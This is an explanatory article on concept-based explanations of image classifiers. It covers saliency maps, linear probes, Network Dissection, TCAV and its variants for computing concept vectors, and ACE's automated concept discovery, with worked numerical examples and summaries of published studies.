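# User-defined concept vectors and automated concept discovery in explaining vision models

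## How image classifiers came to be explained with concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Since the early 2010s, most image classifiers have been deep neural networks. Their makers choose the training data and procedure, but they don't write the rules the trained network uses to tell a zebra from a horse. Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing those rules in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can recognize across many pictures, such as stripes, a wheel, or a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. The methods differ mainly in where the concepts come from. In some, a person picks a concept and supplies pictures of it. In others, an algorithm extracts candidate concepts from the numbers inside the network, and a person then works out what they are.

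### From pixels to class scores

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs and three units in its first hidden layer. In this network, the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. These three numbers are the layer's activations for that input. The next layer uses them to compute its own activations, 3, 0 and 8, and the process continues to the final layer.

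In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, a unit (also called a filter or channel) applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a coarse map of activations instead of one number. However large the layer, its activations for one picture are still a list of numbers, and one can treat that list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

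The last layer outputs one score, or logit, for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explanation methods usually work with the scores instead of the probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a change to the picture can raise the probability of "zebra" just by lowering the scores of other classes, while the zebra score doesn't depend on those other scores.

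The gradient of a class score gives, for each input number, how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. For a score of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) everywhere. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture and describes only the effect of small changes to each one. Taking the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's activations instead shows how the class score would respond to small changes in those activations.

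### What saliency maps leave out

The first widely used explanations of image classifiers scored individual pixels. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value across the color channels, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network and requires no labels beyond those used in training. The maps showed fairly well where the object was. In the 2013 localization contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, boxes drawn from the maps had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for a winning system trained on object locations.

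A heatmap can show which part of an image mattered to a network but leave unclear what the network recognized there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show a map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map highlights the eye and the stripe, but not whether the network responded to their color, their shape or both. Across the birds they examined, the maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body. The same limitation motivates *CRAFT* (2022), a later method for extracting concepts automatically, which describes heatmaps as showing "where" the model looks and not "what" it sees there.

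People can also misread saliency maps without noticing. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They showed two kinds of saliency map to 50 online workers and asked how much the picture and the caption had mattered to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The study was small and the paper proposed an alternative to saliency maps, so it is better evidence that people misread the maps than of how often they do.

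Some maps have a more basic fault in that they depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed its maps. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, were nearly unchanged and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so a practitioner can avoid this fault by choosing a different method. The Northern Flicker problem remains even for maps that pass this test, because they show only a location.

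### Directions and linear probes

The alternative was to look for concepts in the activations. In a layer with only two units, each picture would be a point whose horizontal coordinate is the first activation and whose vertical coordinate is the second. If striped pictures tend to land toward the upper right and plain ones toward the lower left, an arrow of length one from the plain group toward the striped group, say (0.6, 0.8), is a direction for "striped". Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives a picture's position along the arrow. A picture at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a picture at (5, 0) scores 3.

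Cosine similarity divides that score by the dot's distance from the origin, which is 5 in both cases, so only the angle matters. The picture at (3, 4) lies along the arrow, so its cosine similarity is 1, while the picture at (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6. A value of 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction. The same formula can compare two arrows.

A linear probe finds such an arrow from labeled examples. For stripes, researchers record the network's activations on pictures with and without stripes, then fit the straight line that best separates the two groups. The arrow is at right angles to that line. In a real layer, the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the line becomes a flat boundary. The network's own weights stay fixed.

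Accuracy and AUC are two common measures of how well a probe does on pictures it has not seen. Suppose three striped pictures score 5, 3 and 1 along the concept vector, and two plain ones score 2 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 2.5, the probe classifies four of the five correctly, an accuracy of 80%. With a cutoff of 4, it gets only three right. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen striped picture scores higher than a randomly chosen plain one. In this example, the striped picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Ranking at chance level gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

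Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the error of a probe for the 1,000 classes fell almost steadily from 99% on the input pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. They noted that probes could also be used to detect any other factor in the activations. However, a successful probe does not prove that the network learned anything about the property being probed. On handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

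### Network Dissection and Broden

Probes require labeled data. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology merged five existing image collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which they presented in *Network Dissection*. Broden is a probe dataset, a set of labeled pictures for examining a network that was usually trained on different data. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors, and contains over 60,000 images according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018). Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a single pixel can have several. In an example from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the work, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

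Network Dissection matches each unit in a layer to the one of these concepts that it fits best. Bau and colleagues ran all the Broden pictures through a network and found, for each unit, the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the labels, kept the region above that level, and compared it with the pixels labeled for each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the dataset. A unit whose best score exceeds 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept and takes its name. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each would need to share only about 8 pixels to exceed it. Network Dissection reports that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.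 Human raters accepted 71% of the labels they checked in the last convolutional layer of one network.

Early layers contained mostly color and texture detectors, while later layers contained more object and part detectors. Some detected concepts that the network had not been taught. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet one of its units located airplanes. With a simple cutoff, that unit alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet pictures with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally.

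In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found random mixtures of units just as meaningful as single units, and suggested that the meaning lay in the activation space as a whole. The 2017 study tested this by rotating the activations of a 256-unit layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The method then matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so single units are better candidates than random directions. But Fong and Vedaldi learned a weighted combination of units for each Broden concept and found that it usually beat the best single unit, by up to four times even for a concept as simple as a color. Most concepts needed several units, and many units were used for several concepts. Later work therefore looked for concepts mostly among directions, with a single unit as the special case of a direction along one axis.

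### Who should choose the concepts

Network Dissection takes candidate units from the network and names them using a list of concepts that people drew up in advance. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that this limits the method, because a unit that matches a recognizable concept missing from Broden will score poorly. Researchers tried to get past the fixed list in two ways. Kim and colleagues let the user define any concept through example pictures and measured how far a class score depends on it, a method they named TCAV. Others, beginning with ACE, used an algorithm to extract candidate concepts from the activations. Researchers have disagreed about the two approaches ever since.

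Choosing concepts by hand requires labeled examples and knowing in advance which concepts matter. Pictures of stripes are easy to find, but in medicine a researcher may have annotations for only a few hundred patients. Knowing which concepts to test is harder still. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain disease classifier tested for sex, age and income. All three may score highly while the network also relies on a real biological marker that nobody listed, and scoring concepts one at a time would not reveal the omission.

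An algorithm that proposes concepts does not need a predefined list of them, but it returns directions without names. Somebody has to look at the pictures that score highest on each direction, decide what they share, and check the guess. The resulting names can be imprecise. In an example with a Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues treated single channels as candidate concepts and named two of them "red spot" and "black eyes", based on what they call their "subjective understanding" of the example pictures. Their own analysis found that the "red spot" channel also contributed at a red stripe in the bird's tail, so "red" might have been a better name.

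Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, find a similar trade-off in networks designed from the start to reason through concepts. Human labels give more control but scale badly, while concepts learned without labels scale easily but have to be interpreted by users. They judge the concepts learned without labels less trustworthy. That judgment applies only partly to explanations of a finished network, which may be using something no labeler would have thought of, and finding it may be the purpose of the explanation.

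### Readable, used, recognizable

Much of the argument depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a concept can be read from the activations, whether the network uses it, and whether a person can recognize it. A probe tests only the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that activations can hold leftover information that no later computation uses. An earlier review, Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), covered studies that altered a network's activations to see whether it relied on what a probe had found. Those studies reached conflicting conclusions.

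Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture, to count black shapes. They then copied activations from one picture's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but copying activations could change the answer from one to two. The experiment shows that a probe can accurately read information the network does not use, and can do poorly at reading information it does use. Because it tested only one network on an artificial task, it does not show how often either happens in ordinary classifiers.

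Confusing what can be read from a network with what the network uses can mislead someone auditing it. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without any microscope artifact, then examined it with test pictures into which they had pasted one, mostly on melanomas. As the artifact and melanoma became more closely correlated in the test pictures, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose to as much as 12% of the total, although the network could not have learned to rely on it. The artifact was readable because it was in the test pictures, but it would be a mistake to report it as a reason for the diagnosis.

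Evidence that a network uses a concept has to come from the network's output. In the scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found that the four units whose removal most hurt the recognition of ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set these four of the layer's 512 units to zero, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed.

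Whether people can recognize what a direction represents is a separate question from whether the network contains or uses it. The rotated layer in the 2017 experiment held exactly the same information as the original, and a linear probe could have read any concept from it equally well, but four-fifths of the concepts that had matched single units no longer did. A user who supplies pictures of stripes starts with a recognizable concept and must find out whether the network contains it and uses it. An extracted direction comes from the activations, and people may have no word for it even if it drives the class score.

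## TCAV and the case for concepts chosen by the user

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how often a class score would rise if a picture's activations moved slightly toward a concept the user defined with example pictures. Kim and colleagues designed it for people with a question about a trained network, such as whether its zebra score depends on stripes. TCAV gives a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

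### From example pictures to a score

The user begins with two sets of pictures: examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, which are usually random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. The user then picks a layer, runs both sets through the network and records that layer's activations. In a convolutional network, TCAV joins the layer's maps into one list, so a layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid gives 100,352 numbers per picture.

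A linear probe then learns weights w and a constant b that tell the two sets apart. If a picture has activations a, the probe labels it "striped" when w · a + b is above zero, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is w divided by its length. It is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points toward the concept examples.

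TCAV adds a link from this probe to the network's output. Let h(a) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from the activations a. A picture's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative of h along v:

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The middle expression describes moving the activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV and dividing the change in the zebra score by ε. The expression on the right gives the same result from the gradient ∇h(a), so nobody has to move anything. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures whose sensitivity is positive:

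TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

A TCAV score near 1 means that moving toward the concept would raise the zebra score for almost every zebra picture, and one near 0 means it would do so for almost none. A TCAV score near 0.5 means there is no consistent effect.

As an invented example, take a layer with two activations, a CAV for stripes of (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra pictures:

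| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.3 + 0.16 | −0.14 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.48 − 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 | (0, 0.7) | 0 + 0.56 | 0.56 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 1, although its sensitivity is 25 times smaller. Kim and colleagues used only the sign because it makes the score easy to interpret across a whole class, but they noted that one could also use the size. A concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can therefore score 1.0. A high TCAV score shows that a concept's effect is positive for most pictures, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

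Small sensitivities also make the score unstable. If the CAV in the example turned by 11 degrees toward the vertical axis, the sensitivity of picture 2 would become slightly negative and the score would drop to 3/5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found the same effect in real networks. When they used more random pictures as negative examples, the variance of the CAVs between runs fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pictures, but the variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling after an initial drop. They attribute this to pictures with sensitivities near zero, and recommend averaging the score over several CAVs, each learned with different random pictures. Kim and colleagues already averaged scores this way, typically with 500 CAVs per concept, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5.

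### Comparing one concept with another

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions because their example pictures share many features. To separate such concepts, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier with pictures of one concept as positive examples and pictures of the other, instead of random photographs, as negative examples. This gives a relative CAV. With three textures, they contrasted striped pictures with a pool of dotted and meshed ones.

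Suppose random pictures in the two-activation layer cluster around (1, 1), dotted ones around (4, 2) and striped ones around (4, 5), and all three clusters are round and equally wide. The best boundary between two such clusters is perpendicular to the line joining their centers, so the CAV points along that line. The line from random to striped pictures runs along (3, 4), which gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8) used above. The line from dotted to striped pictures runs along (0, 3), so the relative CAV is (0, 1). The first activation, which is high for any texture, no longer contributes. For the same five zebra pictures, the sensitivities are now 0.5, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.7, and the score is 3/5.

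The scores of 4/5 and 3/5 are both correct, since one compares stripes with random photographs and the other compares stripes with dots. Many of the original results, including those for zebras, are relative scores, so they show which of a few listed textures mattered most.

### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and pictures of people of one race were relevant to "ping-pong ball". For zebras, dots received a high score at one layer of GoogLeNet, but that result failed the significance test, and stripes ranked first wherever the CAVs passed the test.

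The method sometimes needed few examples. For the class "dumbbell", the researchers collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier experiment in which a computer-generated picture, optimized to activate a dumbbell neuron, showed an arm holding the weight.

These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence that the method works, because nobody knew independently what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues ran a better test when they varied the reliability of captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The accuracy of the four networks on pictures without captions gave an approximate ground truth. To apply TCAV, they learned one CAV from each class's pictures and another from its captions, with the remaining pixels shuffled.

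For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on images without captions, and the score for the picture concept rose with that accuracy. TCAV thus tracked a difference that the researchers had created between the networks. The cue was unusually clean, though, because the researchers knew exactly what it was and could produce any number of examples of it.

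The comparison with saliency maps is less direct. The online workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show how well people would have understood TCAV. The workers had studied saliency maps from two of these networks and did barely better than chance. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led them to the right concept, the other did not.

In the last experiment, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for an unrelated one. But at level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score, which was consistent with the network often grading level 1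 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at level 1.

This is a good example of how an explanation in medical terms lets a doctor disagree with a network about a particular sign. But it is weak evidence, because one expert judged the results for one network, and the researchers did not change the network and check whether the errors disappeared.

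### Why let the user choose

Kim and colleagues had four goals for TCAV. It should require little or no expertise in machine learning, work for any concept the user can illustrate, leave the network unchanged, and describe a whole class with one quantitative measure. Saliency maps also leave the network unchanged, but users can't choose which concepts the maps show, and the maps don't provide a single measure for a whole class. Someone who wants to know whether ears matter for recognizing cats has to inspect the maps picture by picture.

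The main argument for letting users choose concepts is that they often have a specific question before they examine the network. A bank's auditor may need to know whether a classifier responds to gender, and a doctor whether it responds to a particular lesion. With TCAV they can test this directly, even if nobody considered the concept when training the network. Kim and colleagues point out that curated sets of example pictures already exist for gender and other protected groups. A negative result is also informative, because it concerns a concept the user cares about. An algorithm that extracts its own concepts might return nothing resembling gender, and the auditor would not know whether the network does not use gender or the algorithm missed it.

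Users can also refine a question as they go, for example by replacing "striped" with "striped as opposed to dotted". Each refinement requires new example pictures and a new linear classifier, but no retraining of the network. Because users name the concept at the start, nobody has to guess what its direction represents.

A CAV's name can be misleading, however. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observe that researchers routinely scrutinize directions found by an algorithm, because they have to work out what those directions mean, but rarely question a CAV learned from labeled examples. The label "striped" describes the pictures the user collected, but the vector may capture something else that those pictures have in common.

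To check a CAV, Kim and colleagues suggested sorting new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures showed executives in suits and ties. When they sorted neckties using a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing them. This check can expose an obvious problem with the examples. The direction of a CAV also depends on how one computes it, which can cause errors even when the examples are good.

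### Four ways to compute the vector

By default, the original TCAV code fits a linear support vector machine (SVM). Concept examples have the label t = 1 and negative examples have t = −1. Training the SVM keeps both the average of max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b)) and the length of w small. The max term is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so the hardest examples determine the result. The code also offers logistic regression, which converts w · a + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w · a + b)), and fits the weights that make the actual labels most probable.

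A layer usually has far more activations than the user has pictures, so both methods can fit many different boundaries. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues learned CAVs for 148 objects from Broden in ResNet-50, with 50 concept examples and 50 negative examples each. Logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for every object. Many other boundaries would also have separated them, so the fitting procedure determines which one becomes the CAV. Standard gradient descent moves logistic regression toward the same widest-margin boundary as an SVM, while Adam, another common optimizer, gave noticeably different weights.

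A simpler method skips the classifier. It averages the activations of the concept examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

v ∝ μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference of means has nothing to tune, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster on average than fitting a classifier. In their own tests on tabular data, it also gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, uses the difference of means because Martin and Weller had found it more robust to perturbations than an SVM.

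The fourth method, the pattern-based CAV, starts from a different problem. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, predicted the activations from the label instead. They modeled each picture's activations as a ≈ th + b, where h and b are now both vectors, and chose the h that gives the smallest squared error. For each activation, the solution is its covariance with the label divided by the variance of the label:

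h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

If t is 1 for concept examples and 0 for negative ones, the pattern-based CAV h is the slope of a line through the two group means, so it equals their difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻.

*FastCAV* (2025) replaces the SVM with the vector from the mean of all the images to the mean of the concept examples. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed that this vector is exactly half the difference of means when there are equally many concept and negative examples. Unequal numbers change only its length. The TCAV score depends only on signs, which the length doesn't affect, so both vectors always give the same score. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same direction as the penalty grows. The practical choice is therefore mostly between a classifier's weights and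 a difference of means.

### How a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

Research on brain imaging explains why these two can differ. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

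The same thing can happen with stripes. Suppose the first activation in a layer is the sum of stripes (1 if present, 0 if not) and brightness, while the second is brightness alone. To detect stripes, a classifier needs the weights (1, −1), which cancel out the brightness. But adding stripes to a picture changes its activations by (1, 0). If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 2), adding stripes raises the score by 1. The CAV from the classifier, scaled to length one, is (0.71, −0.71), and the sensitivity along it is −0.71. TCAV would therefore give the wrong sign for this picture, implying that stripes lower the zebra score when adding them raises it.

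If striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average, the difference of means gives the right direction here, (1, 0), because brightness cancels out in the subtraction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls this the encoding direction, along which the activations change when the concept appears. It calls the classifier's weights the decoding direction, which is best for detecting the concept. TCAV measures how the class score changes as the concept increases, so it needs the encoding direction.

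Pahde and colleagues tested whether this matters in trained networks. They added timestamps to skin photographs, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of cartoon birds whose parts they could swap. For each pair of pictures with and without a concept, they took the change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from an SVM. The SVM was better at telling which pictures contained the concept, as the theory predicts. The comparison somewhat favors the pattern-based CAV, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The definition is still reasonable, since it describes what adding the concept does to the network.

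Pahde and colleagues ran a second test on the TCAV scores themselves. They generated ten classes of birds, each defined by a single part, such as a beak or a wing, with all other parts random. A network could succeed only by using the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three reported networks with pattern-based CAVs, but in only one with classifier-based CAVs. The test measured only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would also have counted as a success. In VGG16, however, sensitivity maps showed that noise in the classifier-based CAVs made the result for wings negative when it should have been positive.

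The direction also matters when engineers use a CAV to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on skin photographs in which timestamps appeared only with melanoma, so the network learned to rely on them. When every test picture had a timestamp, its accuracy was 28%. They retrained it with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV, which raised accuracy to 36% with the SVM's CAV and 69% with the pattern-based CAV. For band-aids, which occur naturally in the photographs, the accuracies were 78% and 79%.

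### When the difference of means goes wrong

The advantage of the difference of means depends on everything except the concept averaging out. Suppose that, in the invented layer, striped pictures are brighter than plain ones by 0.5 on average. The difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes in brightness, as it would anything else that tends to accompany the concept. The classifier's direction is still (1, −1), because brightness remains useless once it has been canceled. A classifier can therefore pick up directions unrelated to the concept in order to subtract them.

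In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) encountered this problem with portraits in which a bold watermark usually appeared with a smile. To keep smiles out of the watermark CAV, they took the concept and negative examples from the same class. This works for a watermark, which someone can add to any picture, but it is much harder for a concept like a wheel, which rarely appears without a vehicle.

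More examples do not solve the problem either. If 99 of 100 concept examples share an irrelevant feature, the one exception hardly changes their average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier-based CAVs became more accurate with more training pictures and pattern-based ones did not. The two were almost identical with 10 examples, but with 50 they differed, and the classifier-based CAVs were slightly more accurate at recognizing concepts, at 83% against 80%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures, accuracy fell to 55% and 54%, where chance is 50%, so both kinds of CAV had relied heavily on the backgrounds.

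The choice of method affected the TCAV score less in their experiments than in those of Pahde and colleagues. They moved the activations of dog pictures along a CAV for "dog" and recorded how often the predicted probability of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes rose. With every method, it rose about 70% of the time for dog breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. Most of the differences between methods were a small constant shift, which largely disappeared when they summed each channel over all positions in the picture before learning the CAV. Summing prevents the classifier from giving the same feature different weights in different places.

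The two studies differ in the concepts they tested. Pahde and colleagues worked largely with timestamps, brightness and bird parts that they could vary independently of everything else, and a difference of means works best under those conditions. Objects in ordinary photographs are harder to isolate because they come with typical surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend the difference of means when examples are scarce and a classifier when they are plentiful, while Pahde and colleagues recommend a classifier only for detecting whether a concept is present. A user can compute both from the same activations with little extra computation, and if the two TCAV scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the user cannot safely draw a conclusion about the concept from either.

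## ACE and the case for concepts found automatically

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) cuts a class's training pictures into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a candidate concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* so that nobody would have to choose or label concepts in advance. The case for automatic discovery came partly from researchers who had argued for user-defined concepts. Been Kim, one of the four ACE authors, was also first author of the TCAV paper, which had already suggested that future work could look for ways to identify concepts automatically.

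### The argument for discovery

With TCAV, users learn only about the concepts they ask about. Ghorbani and colleagues consider this inadequate for two reasons. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, and in some settings it is unclear what the candidates are. People may also ask about the wrong concepts, because they choose based on their own ideas of what matters. A method that tests only concepts people have already identified and labeled therefore has little power to discover new ones. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that an explanation method should find the important concepts itself.

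The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't count against every use of TCAV. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that TCAV is useful to people who have well-defined concepts in mind and can supply examples. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to the bank's auditor, who already knows that the question is about gender.

The conclusion needs more support, because an algorithm too can search only a small part of an unlimited space of concepts. ACE searches among groups of neighboring pixels that recur across pictures of one class. For this to work, the concepts the network uses must be among those groups, similar groups must produce similar activations, and people must be able to recognize what similar groups have in common.

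Ghorbani and colleagues require concepts to be meaningful, coherent, and important. A concept is meaningful if different people associate similar meanings with it, and coherent if its examples resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. They consider it important if it is necessary for correctly classifying pictures of the class.

### How ACE extracts concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception V3 for 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes, using 50 training pictures per class. ACE first divides each picture into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. It does this three times, producing about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures, for a total of about 145 segments per picture, or 7,250 per class.

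Inception V3 accepts pictures of only one size, so ACE resizes each segment to fit, ignoring its original proportions, and fills the area around it with gray. It then runs the segment through the network and records the activations at a late layer called mixed_8. The researchers chose this layer as a compromise because earlier layers are better at matching colors and textures, while later ones are better at matching objects.

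Next, ACE groups the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places one center per cluster in the activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, four segments lie at (1, 1), (1, 3), (6, 5) and (8, 5), and two centers start at (1, 1) and (6, 5). The first two segments are assigned to the first center, which moves to (1, 2), and the other two to the second, which moves to (7, 5). Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

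ACE then keeps only the 40 segments closest to each center. At most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments remain, so this step discards at least about 86% of them. ACE also removes clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures. For example, it keeps a cluster of asphalt, which appears in almost every photograph of a police van, but removes a patch of grass from a single photograph. This rule could also remove a rare cue. ACE keeps a cluster found in a quarter of the pictures or fewer only if it has more than 100 segments, so a hospital tag in five of the 50 pictures would need more than 20 segments per picture on average.

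Finally, ACE treats each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples, computes its TCAV score for the class, and ranks the clusters by score. It automates the choice of examples but still uses TCAV to measure importance. TCAV scores don't measure importance as Ghorbani and colleagues define it, because a class score can rise with a concept that the network doesn't need, and testing whether the network needs a concept requires removing it.

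### Whether people recognize the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues first asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six pictures, five of which showed the same concept. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labeled concepts from Broden, compared with 17% for guessing. ACE's clusters were therefore coherent, but both results are too close to 100% to show which kind of concept is better. ACE had also made the task easier by discarding the segments farthest from each cluster's center.

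In another test, participants saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class. They picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then described it in one word. On average, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. Participants therefore agreed much more on which segments belonged together than on what the segments showed. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", names that lead to different predictions about a picture of someone seen from behind.

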